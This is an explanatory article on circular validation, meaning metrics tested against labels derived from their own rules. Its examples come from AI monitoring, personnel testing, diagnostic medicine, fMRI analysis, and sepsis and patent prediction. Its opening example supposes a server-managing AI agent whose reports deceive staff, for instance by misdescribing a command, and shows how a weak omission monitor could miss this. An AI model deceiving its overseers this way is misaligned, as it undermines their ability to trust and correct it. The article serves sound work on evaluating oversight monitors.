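# Circular validation of AI monitors: when a metric is tested against labels built from its own design

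## What circular validation is, and why a high score can mean nothing

Circular validation is an error in testing a measurement. Someone builds a score to track a property that nobody can observe directly, then compares the score with a set of recorded answers, or labels. If the labels came from the same rule, prompt, training step or model as the score, the two would agree even if the score missed the property altogether. Personnel psychologists and physicians knew about this error long before language models existed, and each profession has its own name for it. It matters for AI because developers use automatic monitors to watch AI systems, and the case for trusting a monitor often rests on a single figure for how well it agrees with labels.

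### The parts of a validation

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, to look after its servers. The agent writes a report for the staff after each job, and the company worries that some of these reports deceive them. Deception is the *construct*, the property the company wants to know about. Nobody can observe deception directly in a log, so an engineer writes a program that calculates what fraction of the agent's commands the report leaves out. That fraction is a *metric*, a number computed from data to track a construct. The program becomes a *monitor* when it runs on every live job and alerts an operator whenever the fraction passes 0.4.

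To test the metric, the engineer collects 1,000 past jobs and gives each a *label*, the recorded answer ("deceptive" or "honest") against which she will score the metric. She tunes her program on 500 of the jobs and keeps the other 500 as *held-out data*, which she uses only for the test. She reports the result as an *AUROC* ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"), which is the chance that a random positive example, here a deceptive job, scores above a random negative one. If three deceptive jobs score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 and two honest jobs score 0.4 and 0.1, there are six ways to pair a deceptive job with an honest one. The deceptive job scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

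Whether the AUROC is meaningful depends on where the labels came from. Suppose the engineer hires annotators and, to keep them consistent, tells them to mark a job deceptive if the report leaves out more than two-fifths of the commands. If they follow this rule carefully, the AUROC will be 1.00, or slightly lower if someone miscounts. It would be the same even if omission had nothing to do with deception. An honest agent may leave out forty commands that only list the contents of a folder, and a deceptive one may mention every command but lie about what one of them did. The metric and the labels are wrong about both jobs in the same way, so these errors don't lower the AUROC.

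This is *circular validation*, which means testing a metric against a label that shares its design. We should expect the two to agree whether or not the metric tracks what it is meant to measure. An *independent label* is produced without the metric's rule, inputs, prompts or models, so it could have disagreed with the metric. The company could get one by asking the staff what they believe the agent did and then checking those beliefs against the state of the servers, because the engineer's program reads neither the staff's beliefs nor the state of the servers.

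Even a careful engineer can end up with a circular label. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they turn a vague concept, such as a patient's "healthcare need", into a variable that a model can predict. The interviewees worked with the data they had, weighing validity against simplicity, portability, cost and how well a model could predict the variable. They sometimes switched targets when the first was too hard to predict. Fifteen interviews cannot establish how often this leads to circularity, but a preference for predictable targets favors circular labels, because the easiest label to predict from a set of inputs is one computed from those same inputs.

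### What agreement is evidence of

Agreement between a metric and a label supports the metric only if agreement would have been less likely had the metric missed the construct. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, define it for medical tests as the probability of a result in a patient who has the disease, divided by the probability of the same result in a patient who does not. They also give a real case in which the ratio was 1.0. One study of appendicitis in children found pain in the lower right abdomen in 96% of the children with the disease and 95% of those without it. Within that study, learning that a child had the pain told a doctor nothing about the appendix. (The fault lay in who got into the study. All 1,366 children had undergone surgery to remove the appendix,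 and a child without that pain hardly ever reached the operating table.)

The same ratio works one level up, with the metric in the patient's place:

likelihood ratio = P(agreement, if the metric tracks the construct) / P(agreement, if the metric misses the construct)

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the metric tracks the construct by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the observed agreement between metric and label if the metric tracks the construct, divided by the probability of that agreement if it doesn't. When the design of the label guarantees agreement, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. Someone who gave the metric even odds before the test should still give it even odds afterwards, however high the AUROC.

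Agreement between a metric and its labels can be nearly worthless as evidence even when it isn't fully guaranteed. If a useless metric would agree with the labels 95% of the time and a good one 99% of the time, agreement is only 1.04 times as likely with a good metric as with a useless one. Judging how much the agreement is worth therefore also requires knowing how often a useless metric would agree with the same labels.

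### A worked example

A small model lets us calculate that bottom half exactly. Let C be the true strength of the construct in each case and S the metric's score. Each follows a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and they are jointly normal with correlation ρ (rho). The score measures the construct perfectly when ρ = 1 and is noise when ρ = 0.

The circular label marks a case as positive if S is above its median, which is 0. Every positive case then has a higher score than every negative case, so the AUROC is 1.00. If the label is coded as +1 or −1, the score multiplied by the label is the absolute value of the score, which averages √(2/π), or 0.80. That average is the correlation between score and label, since both have mean 0 and variance 1. It is below 1 only because the label has two values while the score is continuous. Neither calculation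 contains ρ or C, so the results are the same for a perfect metric, a mediocre one and noise.

Now take an independent label: a case is positive if C lies above its median. Draw one positive case and one negative case at random. The AUROC is the chance that the first score, S₁, exceeds the second, S₂. The difference S₁ − S₂ has a correlation of ρ/√2 with C₁ and the same correlation with −C₂, while C₁ and −C₂ are unrelated to each other. For three jointly normal variables with mean 0, the chance that all three are positive is 1/8 plus the sum of the arcsines of their three correlations divided by 4π. Dividing that by 1/4, the chance that C₁ is positive and C₂ negative, leaves

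AUROC = 0.5 + (2/π) × arcsin(ρ/√2)

This gives 0.50 at ρ = 0, as it should for noise, 0.64 at ρ = 0.3 and 1.00 at ρ = 1. A metric that points slightly the wrong way, with ρ = −0.3, gets 0.36, which is worse than chance, but it still gets 1.00 against the circular label.

In practice, labels often depend on both the evidence and the score, as when an annotator looks at the evidence but also glances at the score. We can model this by labeling a case positive when the sum S + C is above its median. By the same reasoning, the AUROC is then 0.5 + (2/π) × arcsin(√(1 + ρ)/2), which is 0.83 for a metric that is pure noise (ρ = 0).

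| Correlation of score with construct (ρ) | AUROC, label from S | AUROC, label from S + C | AUROC, label from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

The mixed label is probably the more dangerous of the two faulty labels, because an AUROC of 1.00 may make a reader suspicious, while 0.83 looks like a genuine result from a decent but imperfect metric.

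Suppose the engineer tests on 100 cases and will accept the metric if its AUROC reaches 0.60. Against the independent label, a metric with ρ = 0.3 passes about 74% of the time and a useless one about 4% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a pass is therefore about 18, so a pass should make her much more confident in the metric. Against the label from S, both metrics always pass, so the ratio is 1 and she learns nothing from a pass. Against the mixed label, both almost always pass, so she learns almost nothing. She could in principle make the mixed label usable by raising the threshold to 0.87, but to choose that figure she would have to know how much of the score had leaked into the labels.

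Held-out data changes none of this. Its purpose is to catch overfitting, where somebody tunes a metric to accidents of particular examples that do not recur in fresh ones. The rule behind a circular label is no accident and it does recur. If the engineer takes the median of S from her first 500 jobs and labels the other 500 by the same cut-off, every positive job in the second half again outranks every negative one, and the AUROC is again exactly 1.00. Jobs from another year or another company would give the same figure as long as the same rule made the labels, and a larger sample would only make the engineer more confident of a number that has nothing to do with deception. (Fresh data does cure a different circularity, familiar from brain imaging, in which researchers use the same data to select what they will test and then to test it.)

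### Construct validity

The example assumes that somebody can observe C well enough to label it. Psychologists usually cannot observe the attributes they study this well, and they worked out early how to deal with that. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) starts from the usual procedure of the time, which was to give people a test, obtain an independent measure of the thing one wants to predict (the "criterion", which is what a label is here), and compute the correlation between the two. This is enough when the investigator cares about the criterion itself, as when an employer wants to predict sales. For an attribute such as anxiety, no single criterion is fully adequate, and the investigator has to ask which attribute accounts for the scores. Evidence on that question is evidence of *construct validity*.

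Their example is an invented test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. These two readings predict different correlations with other measures, so the investigator checks those. The test correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.55 with the loss of intellectual efficiency under painful electric shock, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. Ambition now looks like a poor explanation. The results support the anxiety reading because each could have contradicted it.

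Cronbach and Meehl also doubted that calling a measure the criterion makes it more trustworthy than the test. They imagine checking a drawing test for "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings, then learning that the psychiatrist rated one easy-going patient as rigid partly because he straightened a desk blotter. The test may be as good a sample of rigidity as the blotter incident. They were also wary of matches that are too close. Designers of intelligence tests pick items that children get right more often as they grow older, but an item that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect, because intelligence is not age. An AUROC of 1.00 for deception is similarly suspect.

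None of this forbids starting from a poor label. The first thermometers earned attention because they roughly agreed with the sense of touch, and people later came to trust them over touch. But what Cronbach and Meehl cite for the promotion is that the melting points of a material barely varied on the thermometer, that readings rose almost in a straight line with the pressure of a gas, and that the kinetic theory explained why. Touch supplied none of that. (Whether evidence that guided a design can also count in the design's favour is a separate and older dispute.)

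Researchers have since applied the idea to AI systems. *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook by Truong and Koyejo (2025), has a chapter on whether evaluations measure what they are supposed to measure. One of the book's warnings is about "reasoning" benchmarks that test only the recall of facts.

### Two older names for the error

Personnel psychologists, who check job applicants' test scores against their later job performance, call this error *criterion contamination*. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, gives the standard example. A supervisor learns that an employee got a top score on a critical-reasoning test and then rates that employee's decision-making. The rating may reflect the supervisor's knowledge of the score as much as the employee's ability, in which case the correlation between test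 and rating is partly a correlation of the test with itself.

The classification behind the name comes from Brogden and Taylor's *The theory and classification of criterion bias* (1950), which complained that their profession insisted on validating its tests but gave little thought to the criteria it validated them against. In their scheme, as SIOP adapts it, contamination is any extraneous element in the criterion, and criterion deficiency is the omission of something that belongs there. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) uses "contamination" just as broadly. Contamination in this sense usually doesn't make validation circular. If a supervisor rates tall employees too highly, the ratings become less accurate, but a reasoning test won't appear more valid unless tall people also score higher on it. Validation becomes circular when the extraneous element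 in the criterion is the test itself.

The remedy predates the problem's name. In the chapter on the criteria of vocational success in *A Manual for Developing Scientific Methods of Vocational Selection*, Bingham and Freyd (1926) told investigators to collect ratings from people who did not know which tests were being studied. They warned that raters who knew would tend to have success in the tests in mind when they should be judging success in the job.

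In medicine, this problem is called *incorporation bias*. Ransohoff and Feinstein gave the classic statement of it in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1978, arguing that a test will look better than it is unless one party reads the test and another independently establishes the true diagnosis. They thought that attention to this and to the choice of patients might have spared doctors early enthusiasm and later disappointment over two tests of the time, including one for carcinoembryonic antigen, a substance in the blood.

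Kohn and colleagues define incorporation bias as the bias that occurs when the classification of disease depends partly on the test under study. They find that it raises both sensitivity (the share of sick patients whom the test catches) and specificity (the share of healthy patients whom it clears). In their most direct example, a study reported how well the blood protein troponin T predicted major cardiac events. Those events included heart attacks, which the investigators had defined by raised troponin. The study was mainly about a different protein, so the circular figure was a by-product.

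Another of their examples is closer to the mixed label in the table. To evaluate a blood test called BNP, investigators had two cardiologists decide which patients had heart failure. The cardiologists did not see the BNP results, but they did see the chest x-rays. The investigators then reported that an enlarged heart on the x-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. Kohn and colleagues reply that this shows only how heavily the cardiologists had relied on heart size. The same labels were independent of the blood test but circular for the x-ray, so independence has to be established separately for each metric the labels are used to test.

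Investigators sometimes see the problem but have no better standard to use. *Incorporation bias in studies of diagnostic tests* (2008) discusses a study of scans for detecting a malfunctioning shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. The study counted a shunt as malfunctioning if the neurosurgeon decided to operate on it. The article calls that definition probably reasonable because no other standard was generally accepted, but the surgeons had undoubtedly looked at the scans before deciding. Kohn and colleagues observe that such a study measures how well the test predicts what doctors will conclude, which is a different question from the one its title suggests.

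## Brain imaging: choosing a region and testing it on the same data

Neuroscientists have encountered a kind of circularity that can arise even when every label is sound. A functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in small cubes of brain called voxels. One image typically has between 40,000 and 500,000 of them. Researchers can't discuss each one, so they choose a *region of interest*, a set of voxels that respond in some way they care about, and report what that region does. The analysis becomes circular when they use the same scans to choose the region and to measure it. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call this *double dipping* and demonstrate its effects by running ordinary analyses on artificial data, where they knew the right answer.

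### A difference between A and B that did not exist

A simulated brain of 30 by 30 by 20 voxels was scanned at 200 points in time while an imaginary subject went through four conditions, A, B, C and D. A block of 100 voxels in the middle responded equally to A and B and not at all to C or D, so the true difference between A and B was zero everywhere. The simulation then added random noise and smoothed the result.

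Next they searched for the active region as a researcher would. For each voxel, they tested whether the response to A exceeded the response to D. They kept voxels with a p-value below 0.0001 and discarded clusters below a minimum size. They had set that size by running the simulation 1,000 times with no effect, so that noise alone would produce a surviving cluster at most 5% of the time. The search was strict, and the region it found matched the true block except at the edges, where noise had added some inactive voxels and removed some active ones.

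Finally they averaged the signal across the region and compared A with B in the same scans. In the run they illustrate, the region seemed to respond more strongly to A, with p below 0.01. They repeated the whole procedure 100 times. The difference was significant at the 0.05 level in 20 runs, when about 5 would be expected by chance, and at the 0.01 level in 9 runs, when about 1 would be expected. The distortion disappeared when they used separate data to define the region.

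The difference came from noise in the measured response to A, which enters both the selection contrast, A − D, and the tested contrast, A − B. If each measured response is the true response plus noise, and the noise terms e_A, e_B and e_D are independent and normally distributed with the same variance σ², then the noise in the two contrasts has covariance σ². Each contrast has noise variance 2σ², so the correlation is 1/2. Selecting on A − D favors voxels where e_A happened to be high and e_D low. If the selected voxels have an A − D that is one unit too high because of noise, their A − B will on average be half a unit too high, even though the true responses to A and B are the same.

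The same reasoning shows when a researcher can safely reuse data. If she selects voxels on A + B and then tests A − B, the covariance is the noise variance of A minus that of B, which is zero when she has measured both equally well. If she showed B less often, its average is noisier and the covariance is negative. Selection then favors voxels where noise happened to raise B, so A − B comes out too low. Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn that two contrasts that look unrelated can therefore be dependent.

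### Reading a task from random numbers

Their other demonstration concerns decoding. If a program can use a pattern of brain activity to predict, better than chance, which kind of picture someone is looking at, the pattern must contain information about the picture. In the real experiment they reanalyzed, subjects looked at objects from several categories. In one task they judged whether each object was animate, and in the other whether it was pleasant.

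The team used all the scanning runs to select voxels in the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognizing objects. They kept voxels whose responses differed between any two conditions at p below 0.001. They split the data only after this selection, using odd-numbered runs for training and even-numbered runs for testing. A program compared each test pattern with the average training patterns for two conditions and guessed the more similar one, so chance was 50%. It identified both the category and the task more than 90% of the time.

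Then they replaced the brain data with output from a random number generator and got equivalent results.

The even-numbered runs had already influenced the choice of voxels, so they weren't independent test data. This mistake is easy to miss because the program never trained on those runs. Among thousands of random voxels, a few will by chance differ between conditions in the same direction in both halves of the data, and a search across both halves selects those voxels. When the team chose the voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the category fell to about 75% and remained significant. The flawed analysis had therefore exaggerated a real finding about the category and produced a false one about the task, and nothing in its output distinguished the two.

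To find out how common such analyses were, Kriegeskorte and colleagues read every fMRI study that *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Neuroscience*, *Neuron* and the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2008. Of the 134 papers, 57 (42%) contained at least one selective analysis that was not independent of the selection. Another 20 did not describe their methods well enough to tell. The team did not think that all 57 were wrong in their main claims, and they could not measure how large the distortions were. They suspected that the error spreads because it makes results look cleaner, which appeals to authors and editors.

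### The dispute over "voodoo correlations"

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, came to the same problem through numbers that looked too good. One study of 13 people had reported a correlation of 0.88 between activity in part of the brain and distress at social rejection. Another had reported 0.96 for proneness to anxiety. Measurement error should make such figures rare. If a measure's reliability is its correlation with itself on repetition, then

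expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Vul and colleagues estimated that personality scales rarely have a reliability above 0.8 and fMRI measures rarely above 0.7. At those reliabilities, even if the underlying correlation were perfect, the expected observed correlation would be √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75 (they give 0.74).

Vul and colleagues collected 55 articles, asked the researchers how they had computed their correlations, and received replies for 53. In 28 cases, the researchers had correlated every voxel with the personality or emotion measure, kept the voxels that passed a threshold, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. Vul and colleagues simulated this procedure on pure noise, with 10 subjects and 10,000 voxels. With so few subjects, a voxel needs a correlation of roughly 0.7 to pass at p below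 0.01, so any voxel that passes will show a high correlation. They also found a set of stocks whose prices had a correlation of −0.87 with the temperature on an Alaskan island, by checking 3,315 stocks over ten trading days and keeping those with the strongest correlations.

The procedure can also create false differences between groups. In one study, activity in a region called the insula correlated 0.88 with jealousy in men and −0.03 in women. The researchers had chosen the spot because its activity correlated with jealousy in men. This selection favored a high correlation in men but not in women, so random data could have produced the same contrast.

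The paper by Vul and colleagues had circulated as "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience", and it drew sharp replies. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, said that Vul and colleagues had misdescribed the method. In their account, researchers run a single test across the whole brain, corrected for the number of voxels, to find where a correlation exists. The correlation they then report only describes a result they have already established. Lieberman and colleagues estimated the inflation at about 0.12, which they considered modest. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, also called the argument overstated and objected to the demand that authors retract or restate their results.

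Much of this disagreement goes away if one separates whether a correlation exists from how large it is. A properly corrected test can show that a correlation exists using a single data set, because the correction accounts for the search across the brain, but it does not correct the estimate of the correlation's size. Lindquist and Gelman argued in *Correlations and Multiple Comparisons in Functional Imaging* that the nonzero correlations stand but their reported size is "radically inflated". In *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations"* (2009), Vul and colleagues accepted that corrected whole-brain tests are sound. They also withdrew the suggestion that correlations above 0.74 are impossible, since a correlation in a small sample can exceed its expected value by chance.

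They disputed the claim that everyone had treated the correlations as mere description. One paper, co-written by Lieberman, had compared a correlation from selected voxels with an ordinary correlation between two behavioral measures, and concluded that brain activity explained nearly five times as much of the variation between people (74% against 16%). That comparison makes sense only if the 74% is an estimate of how strong the relationship is.

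The amount of inflation was harder to determine. Of the 78 correlations above 0.74 in the survey, 66 came from nonindependent analyses. This links the method to the extreme values, but we can't use it to work out the correct ones. The difference between the average nonindependent and independent correlations doesn't measure the inflation either, because the studies also differed in sample size, threshold and true effect. Reanalyzing a study's data with an unbiased method would measure it directly, but Vul and colleagues knew of only one such reanalysis. In it, a correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56, so the share of variation explained fell from 66% to 31%. One case can't establish a typical figure, but it shows that the inflation isn't always slight.

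Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but attributed this mainly to small samples combined with strict thresholds, rather than to choosing and testing a region on the same data. The two explanations are compatible, because small samples make the estimates noisy and a strict threshold selects the ones that chance has inflated most. *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* (2017) later found that whole-brain analyses of about 30 people almost always produce a few seemingly large effects, regardless of the true effect sizes.

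About a year after the original papers, five participants from different sides of the debate, including Kriegeskorte, Lindquist, Nichols and Vul, wrote down what they could agree on in *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*. They agreed that slight distortions are common and severe errors less common, and that circular estimates are not useful measures of an effect's size. They disagreed about whether papers should ever print such estimates, even with a warning.

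### Circularity from selection and from definition

The five also discussed what makes a second data set independent, which depends on what biased the first analysis. Scanning the same people again gives new measurement noise, and that is enough to check a region chosen separately for each person. But the second scan still reflects the peculiarities of those individuals, so a claim about people in general has to be tested on new people.

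All of these remedies depend on sound labels, which the studies above mostly had. The labels came from the experimenter's schedule, which determined whether a subject was seeing A or B, or from a questionnaire about jealousy, and not from the voxels. The problem was *circularity from selection*. Researchers searched many noisy measurements, kept the ones that agreed best with the label, and counted chance agreement as part of the effect. In the original data, the measured effect is the true effect plus the average noise of the selected measurements. In fresh data, that noise averages zero, so only the true effect remains. Testing on fresh data therefore works even if the researchers use the same contrast to choose the region and to test it.

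*Circularity from definition* occurs when a label is defined by the same measurement it is used to test. Suppose a researcher labels a trial "fearful" whenever activity in the amygdala, a structure associated with fear, passes some level, and then reports that amygdala activity predicts fear. As with the median-split label, testing on new scans would not reveal the mistake, because she would label them by the same rule.

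Circularity from selection usually shrinks as the sample grows, because there is less noise to exploit, and gets worse as researchers search through more candidates. Circularity from definition depends on neither, and can arise even with a single metric fixed in advance.

A common check for the first error can make the second look like a success. Poldrack, one of the five, recommends shuffling the outcomes at random among the subjects and rerunning the analysis. If the analysis still finds a strong effect, the procedure is creating it. But if the researcher shuffles her "fearful" labels among the trials, she breaks the link her own rule created between the labels and amygdala activity. The amygdala then predicts the labels no better than chance, and her original result looks highly significant by comparison. To expose the problem, she would have to replace the scans with random numbers and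 let her rule make new labels from them. The random numbers would then "predict" the labels as well as the scans did.

Both errors can occur in one project. If the engineer with the server agent tries fifty versions of her omission score and picks the one with the highest AUROC, testing that version on held-out jobs removes the advantage of picking the luckiest one, but the labels are still circular.

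## Sepsis prediction and patent search: models given the rule behind their labels

In machine learning, one group often prepares a data set and another trains models on it, and the second group may never ask how the first made the labels. Hagmann and Riezler (2021) argue in *False perfection in machine prediction* that this division of labor makes circularity from definition easy to miss. They study sepsis diagnosis and the search for earlier patents, two fields in which a fixed rule assigns the labels. When a model's inputs include the measurements that the rule uses, the model can score almost perfectly by reproducing the rule.

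### How Sepsis-3 turns blood tests into a label

Sepsis is a life-threatening failure of the organs brought on by the body's response to an infection. Its early stages are hard to diagnose, and researchers rely on consensus definitions to decide who has it. The current one, Sepsis-3, dates from 2016 and requires both an infection and a decline in organ function. It measures the decline with the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points and adds them up. For the liver, the points depend only on the blood level of bilirubin, a pigment that builds up when the liver fails to clear it:

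| Bilirubin (mg/dl) | Liver points |
|---|---|
| up to 1.2 | 0 |
| above 1.2, up to 1.9 | 1 |
| above 1.9, up to 5.9 | 2 |
| above 5.9, up to 11.9 | 3 |
| above 11.9 | 4 |

A computer that labels hospital records also needs a rule for infection, and the usual one is based on what doctors ordered. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) defines a suspicion of infection as a doctor ordering antibiotics and also taking a sample to look for microbes. Under its definition, the patient has sepsis if the SOFA score rises by at least 2 points between 48 hours before that suspicion and 24 hours after it.

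Suppose a patient's bilirubin rises from 1.0 to 1.9 while the other organs stay the same. The liver score goes from 0 to 1, and the label is "no sepsis". If the bilirubin had reached 2.0, the liver score would have gone to 2, and the label would be "sepsis" as long as a doctor had ordered antibiotics and a blood culture. If the doctor had ordered neither, the label would be "no sepsis" however ill the patient was.

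A programmer could write this rule in a few lines, but researchers routinely train models to predict its output from its own inputs. Hagmann and Riezler cite an overview of 22 studies of sepsis prediction. All but one took their labels from a consensus definition, and the data sets contained the measurements that the definition uses. Schamoni, Lindner and colleagues had already called the practice "inherently circular" in *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction* (2019). The practice continued in the 2025 study, which gave its models 24 hours of intensive-care data, including 41 laboratory measurements, and had them predict whether sepsis, as defined by Sepsis-3, would begin within the next six hours.

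### A test for circular inputs

Hagmann and Riezler wanted to find out from the data alone whether a rule of this kind had produced the labels, and which inputs it used. Correlation is a poor guide to which inputs a rule uses. In their kidney data, all six measurements they considered, including body temperature, correlated moderately with the kidney's SOFA score, although the rule uses only two.

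Their test relies on a generalized additive model, or GAM, which predicts a label by adding up one curve for each input:

prediction = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

The fitting procedure chooses the shape of each curve, which can bend or climb in steps, and anyone can plot the curves to see what each input contributes. To measure how well a GAM reproduces the labels, they use the share of deviance explained:

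D² = 1 − (deviance of the model) / (deviance of a model that always predicts the average)

For a numerical label with normally distributed errors, the deviance is the sum of squared errors divided by the error variance, so D² equals the R² of ordinary regression. D² is 0 for a model that predicts no better than the average label and 1, or 100%, for a model that reproduces every label.

To run the test, the investigator fits a separate GAM to each subset of the inputs and picks the simplest one with a D² close to 1. She then fits a GAM to all the inputs and checks whether the curves for the inputs missing from the chosen GAM are flat at zero. Hagmann and Riezler call this flattening *nullification*.

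Nullification distinguishes inputs that define the label from inputs that are only correlated with it. Suppose a label depends only on x₁, and x₂ tends to rise with x₁. In a model without x₁, the curve for x₂ will slope because x₂ stands in for x₁. Once x₁ is in the model, it accounts for every label exactly, so x₂ adds nothing. If x₁ were only a strong predictor, it would leave some errors, which other inputs could usually reduce. Hagmann and Riezler show that if a GAM can represent the rule, the curves of the irrelevant inputs approach zero as the data grows.

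A positive result doesn't prove circularity on its own. If an input measured the construct without error and the labels were independent and faultless, that input would also explain 100% of the deviance and leave the other inputs with no effect. Investigators can use the test to decide which inputs to ask about, but they then have to find out how the labels were made.

### Patent citations

An inventor who applies for a patent must cite earlier patents that bear on the invention's originality, and a patent examiner then refines the list. To train and test a search engine that could help them both, researchers need to know which earlier patents are relevant to which applications, and they commonly infer this from the citations. A document in the same patent family (the same invention, patented in another country) gets a relevance score of 3, one that an examiner cited gets 2, one that only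 the applicant cited gets 1, and everything else gets 0.

Hagmann and Riezler took 2,000 queries from a data set for finding English patents relevant to Japanese ones, which gave them 425,065 query-document pairs. They described each pair by five inputs. Three were yes-or-no flags, one for each kind of citation. The other two measured how similar the documents were. One compared their words, giving rare words more weight, and the other came from a neural network trained on their text and categories.

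The three citation flags alone explained 100% of the deviance. Adding the two similarity measures complicated the model without improving it, and both their curves were flat at zero. Without the flags, the similarity measures explained 62% of the deviance, so they did contain information about relevance, but that information was redundant once the model had the rule.

Hagmann and Riezler then trained a neural network on 1,500 of the queries to predict whether a document was relevant at all, and tested it on the other 500. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of its "relevant" predictions that were correct with the share of relevant documents it found. With all five inputs, the network reached an F1 of 100%. A second network, trained without the citation flags, reached 75.9%. When they set the flags to zero in the test data, the first network's F1 fell from 100% to 0%.

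The fall to 0% shows that circularity can damage a model as well as inflate its test score. The first network still had both similarity measures at test time, and the second network's 75.9% shows how useful they were, but training had left the first network unable to use them. An engineer choosing between the two on their test scores would have picked the one that fails completely when citations are missing. The test was harsh, because a zero in all three flags means that nobody cited the document, rather than that the citations are unknown, and in the training data a pair without citations was always irrelevant. Still, a database with incomplete citations may well record a missing one as zero.

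A version of this mistake had already occurred in a 2010 patent search competition, where one team extracted the applicant's own citations from each query and added them to its search results. Other researchers later questioned the evaluation, because applicants' citations overlap with the examiners' citations that the competition used as labels.

Models can also receive only part of the rule. A network that saw the applicants' citations and the similarity measures, but neither of the other flags, reached an F1 of 83% and still made substantial use of the similarity measures. When Hagmann and Riezler added the examiners' citations, F1 rose to nearly 100% and the contribution of the neural similarity score disappeared. The 83% is more misleading than a perfect score, as is the AUROC of 0.83 against the mixed label. Examiners' citations are also a poor input for a tool meant to help examiners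 search, because they do not exist yet when the examiner uses it.

### Organ scores and the full sepsis label

Hagmann and Riezler's medical experiments used records of 620 patients in a surgical intensive care unit in Mannheim, Germany. Bilirubin alone explained 100% of the deviance in the liver score, and its fitted curve jumped at the thresholds in the table above. Four other measurements (two liver enzymes, a measure of blood clotting and the heart's output) explained 26% of the deviance when bilirubin was left out of the model and none when it was included.

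The same method works on a finished model whose training data outsiders can't inspect. The investigator feeds it test cases, records its predictions, and fits GAMs to those predictions as if they were labels. A neural network trained on all 45 measurements predicted the liver score with 98.1% accuracy, and a GAM using only bilirubin explained 99% of the deviance in the network's output. A hospital could run this check on a product before buying it.

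In *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023) then withheld bilirubin from a similar network at test time, and its accuracy fell from 97% to 76.3%. The network gave a liver score of 0 in 99.7% of cases, so it had effectively stopped detecting liver failure. Its accuracy was still 76.3% because about 76% of the true scores were 0. A network trained without bilirubin also reached 76%, so by this measure it was no better than a program that always answers 0. In the patent data, by contrast, a network without the rule was still useful.

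The 2023 paper also applied the test to the kidney score and to the complete Sepsis-3 label:

| Label | Inputs that the test picked out | Deviance explained by them | Deviance explained by the other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent relevance | three kinds of citation | 100% | 62% |
| Liver score | bilirubin | 100% | 26% |
| Kidney score | creatinine, urine output | 95% | 25% |
| Sepsis-3 | suspected infection | 98% | 6% |

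The kidney figure reaches only 95% because the rule takes the worse of two scores, one for blood creatinine and one for urine output, and a sum of separate curves cannot exactly reproduce a maximum. An investigator who required a perfect fit would have missed the rule.

The Sepsis-3 result is stranger because the test discarded SOFA as irrelevant, even though the definition requires organ failure as well as infection and the inputs included each patient's highest SOFA score in the past 24 hours. Hagmann and colleagues traced this to the patients, since nearly everyone in that intensive care unit had some organ failure. Of 28,122 observations with a suspected infection, only 522 had a SOFA score below 2, so the infection criterion determined the label in the other 98%.

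The test finds the inputs that are enough to reproduce the labels in a particular data set. The rule may use more inputs than these, so the test can't show that an input isn't circular. The sepsis label in Mannheim was also very nearly a record of doctors' decisions, because "suspected infection" meant that a doctor had ordered antibiotics and blood cultures, and a model given those orders as an input would have been given the label.

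### Whether forecasting breaks the circle

Someone who builds an early-warning system may object that this problem applies only to diagnosis. A liver score computed from this morning's bilirubin is obviously a function of that value, but a warning system uses this morning's values to predict tonight's label. That label depends on measurements nobody has taken yet, so the prediction can fail.

Riezler and Hagmann reply in a set of lecture slides that the prediction can still be circular despite the delay. A patient's measurements change slowly, so the present value largely determines the next one. Data preparation can make the two values identical, because hospitals don't measure everything every hour and researchers often fill the gaps by carrying the last value forward. If a laboratory measures bilirubin once a day and a programmer copies the result into each of the following hours, then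 for 18 of the 24 hours the value six hours later is the laboratory result the model already has. For those hours, the model can predict the future liver score by looking up the present one.

This reply is strongest for models that predict whether a patient will be in a state of sepsis, and weaker for models that predict its onset. Sepsis-3 in its usual form requires a *rise* of 2 points, and a value carried forward never rises, so a model that assumed nothing would change would miss every onset. To predict onset well from measurements such as bilirubin, a model has to detect something about how the patient's condition will change. The delay therefore removes some of the circularity. How much it removes depends on how the researchers defined the target, how often they had real measurements, and whether they dropped the hours after onset.

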